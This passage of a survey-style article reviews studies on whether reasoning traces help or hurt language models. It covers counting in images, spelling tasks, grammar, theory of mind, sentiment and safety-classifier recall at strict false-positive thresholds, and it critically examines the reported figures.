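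The information does reach the model. In a vision model, a separate network turns the image into lists of numbers before it enters the language part. The researchers trained a small program to predict the counts from the numbers that Qwen3.5-27B's language part receives, and it got every colour right for 65.0% of the objects, compared with 3.0% for the model itself. When they showed the same blocks as separate flat tiles, the model's score rose to 52.4%, so it could count coloured squares fairly well, but not when they formed a 3D object.

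Training the language part on 800 examples of the task raised the model's score from 3.0% to 68.6%, with no change to the network that processes the image. The trained model then correctly identified the most common colours 35.0% of the time when given the images, but 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text instead. When those counts were fully correct, it answered correctly 99.4% of the time.

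This result directly supports the hypothesis. Comparing the facts was almost trivial once they were in words, but models had trouble extracting them from the image, and more reasoning did not fix this. A model could write the counts in its trace and then compare them, but without special training it would nearly always get at least one count wrong.

### Teaching a vision model to reason

Larger losses can appear when developers add reasoning through training. *Unlocking Cognitive Capabilities and Analyzing the Perception-Logic Trade-off* (Zhang, 2026) describes MERaLiON2-Omni, a 10-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asia that accepts text, images, video and sound. The team first trained a version that answers directly, then trained it further on 423,000 written reasoning examples and about 21,000 examples involving text, images, sound or video.

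The reasoning version gained 11.2% in mathematics, but its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 79.0% on multiple-choice questions about images and from 87.5% to 81.6% on similar questions about videos. Its word error rate when reading text in images rose from 12% to 18%. Wordier answers could explain part of that increase, but the rate still rose from 8.4% to 14.0% when the team ignored added words.

Zhang identifies two kinds of failure. In "visual over-interpretation", the model produces a plausible account that the picture barely supports. In "temporal drift", the trace gradually becomes less accurate about when sounds occurred. Reasoning helped with clips shorter than ten seconds, but the drift appeared in recordings longer than thirty.

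These losses can't be attributed to the trace alone, because the two versions have different weights. Most of the added training used text, which may have weakened the model's handling of images. The method for making the training examples may also have contributed. When several sample traces disagreed about a detail, such as the colour of a hat, an automated judge replaced it with a vaguer description. This discourages the model from inventing details, but it could also teach it to overlook details it needs to answer multiple-choice questions.

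### Letters inside words

Text input can also leave out what a question asks about. A language model receives tokens instead of letters, and in *SyntaxBench* the English words averaged 3.2 letters per token. Without reasoning, the models counted the letters correctly in 97.7% of one-token words, but in only 46.2% of words that took six or more tokens. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. The two sets of models overlap only partly, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference, but the results fit the hypothesis that spelling a word out turns its letters into separate items that the model can count.

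Qwen3.6-27B took the same tests in both modes. The table gives its accuracy in percent when the prompt contained four worked examples.

| Task | Off | On | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the letters | 98.0 | 100.0 | +2.0 |
| Say whether a letter appears | 98.1 | 99.0 | +0.9 |
| Find the longest string | 97.5 | 96.5 | −1.0 |
| Count the edits that turn one string into another | 32.8 | 29.8 | −3.0 |
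| Recognise a palindrome | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

The palindrome result is surprising because the model can solve the task in writing by spelling the word backwards and comparing the two. Nearly all the extra errors with reasoning were true palindromes that the model rejected. It recognised 90.8% of palindromes without reasoning and 77.3% with it, while it classified almost every other string correctly in both modes. Mistakes in spelling words backwards would produce this pattern, since one wrong letter makes a palindrome look like an ordinary word but rarely makes an ordinary word look like a palindrome.

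The loss also depended on the prompt. Reasoning raised the palindrome score from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it from 89.9% to 81.9% when the prompt contained one. The examples showed only a question and its answer, without any working, so they may have encouraged the model to check less carefully. *SyntaxBench* instead attributes the loss to interference from varied formatting in the reasoning trace. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

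Gemma4-31B may have scored the same in both modes simply because reasoning never started, rather than because the task was already too easy. The log records zero reasoning tokens for this model, and its scores on three of the tasks are exactly the same in both modes. But the log also records zero on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, which was tested only with reasoning on, so the zeros could be a logging error.

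### Counting identical items

Counting identical items is a cleaner test of the hypothesis. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave models strings such as a row of comma-separated *a*'s and asked how many items there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. Across 205 models, the median capacity was about 50 items and the highest was 627.

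Identical items make it hard for a model to keep its place while counting, even though counting seems easy to put into words. In a list of names, the model can write "Maria, 37" and later find Maria again, but in a row of identical letters, a note of "37 so far" doesn't show which letter was the 37th. According to Dai and Fan, a trace can carry a running value only if the model can name that value and find its place again in the text.

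If they are right, reasoning should help with other long tasks but not with counting. They compared 77 pairs of settings, each using the same weights with reasoning on and off, and included a pair only after verifying that the off switch worked. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. On an object-tracking task, reasoning increased the load that models could handle severalfold. Three reasoning models also followed chains of references and streams of updates at up to several times their counting capacity. These tasks are also long, but each step produces a value that the model can write down and look up later.

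Token limits explain little of the missing gain. Sixteen models ran out of output tokens while reasoning. When Dai and Fan gave them four times as many, their capacity rose by a median of about a dozen items, but the median difference between the two modes across all pairs rose only from zero to one. Ten of the sixteen still hit a limit, so their full capacity remains unknown.

Copying the string is also hard. Two models asked only to reproduce it did so perfectly for a few hundred items, then began to make mistakes. A model has to reproduce the items in its trace to number them, so the written method also has a limit.

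### Can a written procedure replace a better silent one?

The counting probe is a rough test of this idea. If reasoning gave a model a second method and the model always used the better one, its capacity would rise or stay level. If the written method instead replaces the silent one, capacity should fall in models that count well silently and rise in those that count badly.

Dai and Fan found that the median change was zero, but some models gained or lost a lot. They conclude that reasoning supplies "a different mechanism with its own capacity". We would expect large losses if a written method replaced the model's usual one, and the gains show that the written method is sometimes better. Small changes mean little, because repeated measurements of the same model usually differ by a few percent and occasionally by 20% to 30%.

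Evidence also suggests that models track counts internally. In six open models, within the range where each could count reliably, a simple formula applied to the values in an early layer gave the exact count between 69% and 96% of the time. It was right less often at the last layer. Beyond the reliable range, the early values still rose with the true count, while the last layer's estimate fell. So the network contains some information about the total even when the model can no longer state it.

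Replacement is therefore a plausible explanation, but the probe doesn't prove it. A model might instead count correctly in its trace and then report the wrong number, or training might have made its non-reasoning mode better at this kind of question. A direct test would take strings that a model counts correctly only with reasoning off, end its trace after a few tokens, and check whether the correct count returns. If it did, the silent method would still be working and the longer trace would be overriding it. The totals from the block objects also support replacement, because the models' direct estimates were clearly better than the sums of their own counts.

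### Translation and grammar

People often notice bad grammar before they can name the rule, so grammar seems like a task where reasoning might fail. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested grammar and translation in about 30 languages, comparing 27 settings with reasoning added against the same models without it.

In the translation task, a model translated an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three other models scored how much of the meaning survived, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. On the 50 hardest sentences, reasoning raised the score in all 27 settings, by an average of 0.05.

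The grammar task asked whether a sentence had any grammar or spelling issues and required a one-word answer, yes or no. Each language had 50 faulty sentences and 50 correct ones. The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for chance and −1 if every answer is reversed. When the two groups are the same size, it equals

(*r* + *s* − 1) / √(1 − (*r* − *s*)²)

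where *r* is the share of faulty sentences the model flags and *s* is the share of correct sentences it accepts. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero by convention.

Most models improved on grammar too, but a few became much worse. The table shows two of the gains and the three largest losses that Burkert and colleagues report.

| Model | Change in grammar score with reasoning |
|---|---|
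| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | +0.23 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.23 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | −0.25 |
| Mistral Small 4 | −0.28 |

All three models that got worse at grammar with reasoning on got better at translation, so reasoning had not damaged their command of languages in general. The losses also did not come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. With reasoning on, 35.5% of Grok 4.20's answers did not begin with a clear yes or no, compared with none when it was off, but another model recovered the intended answer every time. Grok's accuracy fell from 60% to 49%, which is no better than guessing.

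The choice of sentences makes the gains harder to interpret. Linguists kept a sentence only if it misled at least two of five chosen models, and the final test used the hardest sentences. A model that makes the same mistakes can therefore score below zero, the score expected from random answers. GPT-5.4 scored −0.16 without reasoning and +0.07 with it, so more than half of its gain only brought it up to chance. GPT-5.5 rose from −0.07 to +0.18, and most of that gain was above chance.

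The models that Burkert and colleagues checked scored far better on ordinary errors, from 0.68 to 0.94, with GPT-5.5 at high effort reaching 0.90. A fall on the hard sentences therefore doesn't mean that reasoning would cause a similar loss in proofreading everyday text.

Translation fits the hypothesis fairly well. The hardest sentences often depended on implied meaning or on who did what, and a model can write those facts down before it translates. Grammar fits less well, because the knowledge can be put into words even if a particular model can't state it. Every faulty sentence broke a rule that a linguist had explained in writing. One Finnish sentence, for example, used *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*.

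This could explain why models differ. Writing out a grammar rule would help a model if the rule is right, but a wrong rule might lead it to abandon a correct initial judgment. The test can't confirm this because it records only yes-or-no answers, so a model may get credit for flagging a faulty sentence for the wrong reason. Comparing the rules in the traces with the linguists' explanations would show whether the models that lost accuracy had stated the wrong rules.

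## Social reasoning, common sense and first impressions

If a wrong grammar rule can displace a correct judgment, the same might happen on other tasks where people rely on a first impression. Psychologists know several tasks on which people do worse when they think aloud. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) turned six of them into tests for language models. They predicted that writing out steps would harm a model only on tasks where it shares the limitation that makes people do worse. For example, faces are hard for both people and models to describe in words, but models don't share people's small working memory.

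### Six tasks from psychology

Liu and colleagues expected written steps to do harm on three of the tasks:

- **Artificial grammar:** The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether a new string followed them too.
- **Face recognition:** The model saw one face and had to find the same person among five pictures. Everyone pictured fitted the same verbal description.
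- **Rules with exceptions:** The model sorted ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback, and went through the list again until it made no mistakes. One feature predicted the class 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly.

The table compares direct answers with step-by-step prompting.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, % correct | 87.5 → 64.4 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 70.7 → 62.7 |
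| Face recognition, % correct | 64.0 → 51.2 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 44.0 → 29.6 |
| Rules with exceptions, passes needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |

Other models also lost accuracy on the first two tasks, though often by only a few points. The study's best-known figure, a loss of 36.3 points on artificial grammar, comes from comparing two related but separately trained models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

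The vehicle task shows most clearly how the harm can arise. The earlier vehicles and their correct classes were still in the prompt, so a model could look up the colour and copy the class. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it stopped improving at about eight vehicles correct out of ten, the score the 80% rule would give.

On the other three tasks, models mostly did not show the human pattern. People who explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. On one set of such statements, GPT-4o instead improved from 53.2% to 93.9% with reasoning steps. It was close to guessing without them, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best score without steps on that set, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. No model changed significantly on a task about tilting glasses of water. On a task of choosing among four apartments with many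 listed features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% when one apartment was clearly best, but Llama 3.1 70B fell from 43% to 20% because it often gave no answer after its steps.

The human findings were therefore better at predicting where models would lose accuracy than where they wouldn't. Liu and colleagues concede that other versions of the last three tasks might also have produced losses. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they call the effects on these tasks mixed.

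All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later studies have mostly tested the idea on other tasks. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, used word associations. In one of their fifteen tests, the model labels each word in a list about careers and families with a man's or a woman's name. The bias score is

(share of career words given a man's name) + (share of family words given a woman's name) − 1

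A score of 1 means complete stereotyping and 0 means no bias. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only slightly, from 0.519 to 0.491.

Reasoning did not significantly change any model's associations for words like "cause", which is neutral but often appears near bad events. If reasoning replaced automatic associations with considered judgments, it should have weakened these too, even though they have nothing to do with social groups. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring out values that developers trained into some models, which would explain why only stereotypes weakened.

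### Beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested it in nine models or modes on three benchmarks. In HiToM, people move an object between containers and leave the room at different times. An order-0 question is about where the object is, an order-1 question is about where someone thinks it is, and an order-4 question is about where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks it is. ToMATO covers the thoughts and feelings of people in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states in short stories.

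The table gives the change in accuracy with reasoning, in percentage points.

| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, same weights | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, same weights | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| o3 against GPT-4o | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| o4-mini against GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |

Reasoning went with lower scores on ToMATO and higher scores on ToMBench in every comparison, so "social reasoning" doesn't behave as a single ability. On HiToM the direction depended on the model, as the scores for each order show:

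| Order | Qwen3-8B off | Qwen3-8B on | Qwen3-32B off | Qwen3-32B on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 52.9 | 42.1 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 37.9 | 24.6 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 36.7 | 20.8 | 40.4 | 44.6 |

Reasoning lowered the smaller model's accuracy from order 2 upwards but raised that of the larger model, Qwen3-32B, at every order. At order 4, it helped Qwen3-32B on 49 questions but hurt it on 39. The published counts imply a total of 240 questions at that order.

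The effect of reasoning on questions about different kinds of mental state also varied between models. On ToMBench, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on questions about beliefs from 65.6% to 83.3% but lowered its score on questions about what people know from 55.5% to 47.9%. It raised Qwen3-32B's score on the knowledge questions from 46.2% to 53.4%.

### Long deliberation or a short limit?

Gong and colleagues attribute the losses partly to overlong reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest. Effort made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks.

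A simpler explanation is that reasoning traces ran past the output limit. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, wherever they could set a limit. The wrong answers cluster where the cap would have cut traces off. Higher effort would also make o3 hit such a cap more often. Counting the missing answers would show how much of the loss comes from truncation.

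The experiments with shorter reasoning fit the same explanation. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made the model answer, it scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% with unrestricted reasoning and 55.8% with reasoning off. Once the model reliably produced an answer, reasoning raised its score by about 15 points over having reasoning off, although the researchers picked the limit after seeing the results. The best limit also varied by model and benchmark.

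They also tried ending the trace when the word "wait" kept appearing, since it often marks a fresh round of checking. This raised the HiToM score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a distilled model (one trained on a stronger model's outputs), from 57.1% to 70.1%. It also raised Qwen3-8B's ToMATO score from 64.8% to 70.0%, about the same as with reasoning off. Most of the other changes on ToMATO and ToMBench were small, and a few were negative.

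### Working backwards from the options

HiToM normally lists 15 containers as possible answers. Gong and colleagues noticed that in some traces, the model looked for a reason to pick each container instead of following the story to its end. They removed the options and had the models name the container themselves. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. Changing only the answer format therefore turned reasoning from a disadvantage into an advantage for Qwen3-8B. Reviewing 15 options takes many tokens, so part of the improvement could again come from avoiding the token cap.

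Think-to-Match hid the answer options while the model reasoned and showed them just before it answered. This raised scores on HiToM but not on the other two benchmarks. A question such as why one child smiled at another has many reasonable answers, and a model that reasons without the options may settle on one that isn't listed. Think-to-Match also used the "wait" rule, so its gains on HiToM can't be credited to hiding the options alone.

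Other studies found more benefit from reasoning. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models were more robust when a familiar psychological test was reworded or altered. They attribute this to the models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new kind of social understanding. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that several popular theory-of-mind benchmarks allow shortcuts, and that on cleaned data, models trained to reason before answering did better than models trained to answer directly.

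### Trick questions

Common-sense puzzles seem a natural place for a first impression to go wrong. A typical one in Tang (2026), *BrainBench*, concerns a rental car due back at an agency across the street: should the customer walk or drive? The benchmark has 100 such questions in 20 categories, with five questions in each. With extended thinking, GPT-5.4 rose from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3%. The changes in some of the categories were much larger:

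| Category | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic and social intent, such as sarcasm or an indirect request | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Answer already stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Stereotyped assumptions | 0.0 | +20.0 |
| Object that must be present, such as the rental car | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| Scope of a word, such as "exactly" or "at least" | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Negation and exceptions | −13.3 | 0.0 |
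| Everyday misconceptions about physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Differences of this size could easily be noise. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three. Each category score would then rest on 15 answers to five questions, so one answer moves it by 6.7 points, and the 26.7-point loss in physics amounts to four answers. A single question that goes from always right to always wrong lowers the score by 20 points. Even a change in the same direction on all five questions in a category would happen by chance one time in sixteen, and with 20 categories and two models, there are 40 chances for it to happen.

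The gain on social intent is the most believable because both models improved, though on the same five questions. The losses are weaker evidence, since no category with a published change fell by more than one answer in both models, and on the wording questions one model's score rose while the other's fell. The overall gain reversed on a Chinese translation of the benchmark, where thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 65.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 83.3% to 80.0%. Tang attributes the category losses to overthinking a correct intuition, but the scores aren't enough to rule out random variation.

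### Judging sentiment

Researchers have far more data on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) compared 504 configurations on three datasets: IMDB film reviews with two labels, Amazon reviews with five, and GoEmotions, which contains social media comments with 27 emotion labels. They scored models with F1, a measure out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

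In their summary, they warn of losses of up to 19.9 points on the two-label task, a figure from another sibling comparison, between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The table separates the seven models tested with reasoning on and off from the five pairs of separately trained models, most of which match a distilled reasoning model with the model it came from. It gives the average change in F1 with reasoning, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with the number of examples that gave the best score.

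| Dataset | Same weights, no examples | Same weights, best | Separate models, no examples | Separate models, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (2 labels) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −5.9 | −1.3 |
| Amazon (5 labels) | +0.5 | −3.0 | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| GoEmotions (27 labels) | +4.3 | +3.4 | −2.2 | +2.0 |

Switching reasoning on in the same model made almost no difference to scores on film reviews. It raised scores in nine of 14 comparisons, and the largest loss was 2.2 points. Every model already scored between 94.8 and 98.2 without reasoning or examples, which left little room to improve. Results on Amazon reviews varied widely, from a loss of 10.2 points to a gain of 12.2. On GoEmotions, reasoning raised scores in 12 of 14 comparisons. The largest gain was 16 points, for Mistral's Magistral-24B, which had the lowest score of the seven models without reasoning and took about 26 times as long per text with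 it.

DeepSeek-R1's large drop also disappeared when the prompt contained examples, and both DeepSeek models then scored 99.3. If the drop had come from R1 reasoning its way out of obvious verdicts, examples would probably not have eliminated it. Unreadable answers may have caused some of the drop, since the prompt required JSON and examples make the required format clearer.

Huang and Wang instead describe traces in which the model dwells on a minor fault in a clearly positive review and sometimes reverses its verdict. This may happen, but the same-weights results make it unlikely that it happens often. Huang and Wang also argue that reasoning helps more as the number of labels grows. But the datasets also differ in subject and style, and many of the 27 emotions overlap. Whether a comment expresses sadness or disappointment is partly a matter of opinion, so a higher score there may mean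 a closer match to the annotators' habits.

### Fast and slow thinking

Many researchers explain such results by comparing a model's direct answers to people's fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking and its reasoning traces to their slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) applied this analogy to trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Writing out steps helped models avoid these mistakes, but ChatGPT models solved most of the questions even when told to give the shortest possible answer, so a model's direct answer can be as good as a person's considered one.

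The clearest evidence of a model abandoning its first answer comes from sentences with two valid readings. "Some students passed" usually implies that not all of them did, but it is literally true even if all of them did. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested how reasoning affects the choice between these readings. Reasoning shifted 30 of 40 open models towards the strictly logical reading of "some", "or" or both. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B took the "not all" reading 51.3 percentage points less often.

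Kou and colleagues also cut traces short and forced an answer at each point. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" for 36% of items with an empty trace, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% at the end, so the trace moved the model away from an answer it would have given earlier. People seem to shift in the opposite direction, from the literal reading to "not all", as they get more time. Under time pressure, adults more often accept "Some elephants are mammals", which is acceptable only on the literal reading, although psychologists dispute how to interpret this.

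A benchmark would record the shift as a large loss of ability if it accepted only "not all", and as a gain if it accepted only the literal reading. The answer format also affects the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "not all" 21.2 points more often at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest when the question was yes or no, but 5.1 points less often when it had three options. Reasoning does not make models literal about everything. Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points at interpreting indirect answers to questions, in line with the gain on social intent in *BrainBench*.

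Slow thinking also often fails to catch a mistaken first impression, though the analogy predicts that it should. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much sources influence three Claude models and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. In both modes, sources with flawed numbers swayed the models about as much as sources with sound methods.

The length of a reasoning trace is a poor guide to how much deliberation a question needs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces for sentences that people find hard to parse. But the model also commonly wrote about 1,000 tokens, and sometimes about 3,000, on simple control sentences that people understand at once.

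## Confidence, false alarms and declining to answer

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model is in its answers, which matters for some uses. A company that screens messages for dangerous requests may want to block only the clearest cases, because wrongly blocked messages annoy customers. Someone who asks about an obscure fact may prefer "I don't know" to a confident guess. Reasoning can raise accuracy and still make a model worse for these uses if it also makes the model more confident when it is wrong.

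### Equal false alarms, fewer catches

A safety classifier gives each message a score between 0 (certainly safe) and 1 (certainly unsafe). The operator chooses a decision threshold, and the system flags every message that scores above it. Recall is the percentage of unsafe messages that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the percentage of safe messages that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a fair comparison of two classifiers measures their recall at the same false positive rate.

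*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared results with reasoning on and off for a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier was more accurate with reasoning on (80.6%) than off (76.9%). But when the researchers raised the threshold until the false positive rate was 1%, recall was 40.0% with reasoning off and only 13.8% with it on.

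Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are unsafe. These rates would give the following results.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts caught | False alarms | Share of flagged prompts that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, strict threshold | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| Reasoning on, strict threshold | 14 | 99 | 12% |
| Reasoning on, default threshold | 77 | 1,515 | 5% |

The last row shows why an operator might want a strict threshold. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a system that never flagged anything would be right on about 99% of these prompts.

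### Nineteen comparisons

Chegini and colleagues made nine comparisons like this on safety and ten on hallucination detection, in which a model judges whether the supplied documents support an answer. They tested ordinary models prompted to reason, reasoning models with their built-in reasoning on and off, and models fine-tuned for the task. To get a score, they wrote the start of the model's verdict and read the probabilities it gave to the two possible labels, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe". When reasoning was on, they did this after the model had finished its trace.

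The table shows six of the comparisons, in percent, with the result for reasoning off before the arrow and on after it.

| Task and model | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 | 62.6 → 46.0 |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 59.1 → 40.2 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-14B (prompted) | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 | 62.3 → 59.7 |
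| Hallucination, fine-tuned Lynx-8B | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 | 59.0 → 60.5 |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 | 65.6 → 69.1 |
| Hallucination, K2-Think | 83.1 → 85.7 | 54.4 → 53.3 | 69.6 → 68.2 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 comparisons, but it lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19, by 1 to 26 points. At a 5% false positive rate, reasoning still lowered recall for every safety model but raised it for half of the hallucination detectors.

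Some results differ greatly from the averages. On CovidQA, a set of coronavirus questions, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%, and the other two reasoning models gained about as much. Chegini and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the good CovidQA answers at the default threshold, so reaching 1% took little adjustment. Reasoning also raised K2-Think's recall on one safety dataset from 28.4% to 40.9%. The choice of label doesn't seem to explain the losses. In the 2026 conference version, Chegini and colleagues changed the capitalisation of the two safety labels for one model, and its recall on three datasets was still lower with reasoning.

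The accuracy gains from reasoning on safety may have little to do with better judgment. AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. It was higher with reasoning off in seven of the nine safety comparisons, including for the fine-tuned Llama (0.884 against 0.855), so that classifier's lower accuracy without reasoning probably came from a poorly placed default threshold. On hallucination detection, reasoning improved the ranking in seven of ten comparisons, so more of the accuracy gain there came from better judgment.

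### How mistakes reach the top of the ranking

With reasoning on, most of the fine-tuned Llama's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. With reasoning off, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, especially when the model was wrong. To see how the extreme scores arise, the researchers cut off traces after each token and read the score. One harmless prompt asked for a script for a 60-second video about making money with AI tools. The model initially put the chance that the prompt was unsafe at 9%, but raised it to 99% after the trace mentioned vulnerable people and get-rich-quick schemes.

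The average score of wrongly flagged items also rose steadily during the trace. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers selected items that ended with a high score.

Recall falls because, with reasoning on, some safe messages score higher than many unsafe ones. A few such messages are enough to lower recall when the limit on false alarms is strict. With 1,000 safe messages and a 1% limit, the operator can flag at most ten safe messages, and so can catch only the unsafe messages that score above the eleventh-highest safe one. More extreme scores wouldn't lower recall if their order stayed the same, because the operator could move the threshold to 0.999 and catch just as many unsafe messages.

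One likely cause is that the researchers read each score after a single trace. A model might write many different traces for the same message, and its overall probability of answering "Unsafe" is

sum over all traces of (chance of writing the trace) × (chance of "Unsafe" after that trace)

Suppose 60% of the possible traces conclude that a message is unsafe, and the model is 99% sure of its conclusion each time. The overall probability is about 0.6, but any single trace gives a score of 0.99 or 0.01. The uncertainty is in which trace the model writes, so averaging the scores from several traces might recover some of the lost recall.

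Wrong labels could also exaggerate the loss. If 2% of the messages in a large group labeled "safe" were actually unsafe, a classifier that correctly gave those messages high scores could use up its allowance of false positives on them. No model exceeded 71% accuracy on the SafeRLHF dataset, which suggests that at least some of the labels are debatable.

### Stated confidence and combined scores

A model can also state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tested this on the safety datasets by giving QwQ-32B a new prompt that asked for both a label and a number. The table shows recall, in percent, at a 1% false positive rate.

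| Source of the score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Stated confidence | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Reasoning improved stated confidence but worsened token probabilities. Stated confidence still worked poorly in both modes, with zero recall on five of the nine datasets without reasoning and on four with it. The researchers blame the coarse numbers. If a model states "95" for many safe and unsafe messages, no threshold can separate them.

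Combining the two modes improved hallucination detection at a low false-positive rate. For each answer, the researchers averaged the token-probability scores from QwQ-32B with reasoning on and off. Accuracy was 86.0%, about the same as with reasoning alone, but recall at 1% false positives was 58.0%, compared with 51.8% for the better single mode. When a good answer gets an extreme score in only one mode, averaging moves its score back towards the middle. On safety, the combination outperformed the better single mode in three of the five prompted models, by at most 1.3 points. It also requires two runs per message and a model that still has both modes.

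A simpler remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is, say, 90% certain. With reasoning on, this raised recall on the ToxicChat dataset from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Turning reasoning off still gave better results overall.

### Why calibration studies can disagree

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight.

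Chegini and colleagues cite two studies with different findings. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning improves calibration on average. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models are often overconfident and sometimes become more so as they reason more deeply.

A classifier can be better calibrated and still have worse recall at a strict threshold. An invented example shows this, in which a classifier gives each of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe messages one of only two scores.

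| Score | Unsafe messages | Safe messages | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 800 | 25 | 97% |
| 0.17 | 200 | 975 | 17% |

This classifier is perfectly calibrated and 89% accurate. But flagging the first group gives a false positive rate of 2.5%, and no threshold can split that group, so recall is zero if the operator allows only 1% false positives. Calibration error averages over all the scores, while recall at 1% false positives depends almost entirely on the highest scores among safe messages.

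Whether reasoning appears to help can also depend on how confidence is measured. For QwQ-32B, a study of stated confidence found that reasoning helped, while a study of token probabilities found that it did harm.

### Questions that have no answer

A model should decline to answer some questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the user states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary details, some rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. Their main measure was the percentage of unanswerable questions on which a model declined to give a definite answer.

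Two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average than the models they were trained from, and the drop also appeared in mathematics and science. This compares different models rather than the same model with reasoning on and off, so the extra training could have changed how willing the models were to decline, regardless of what they wrote in their reasoning traces.

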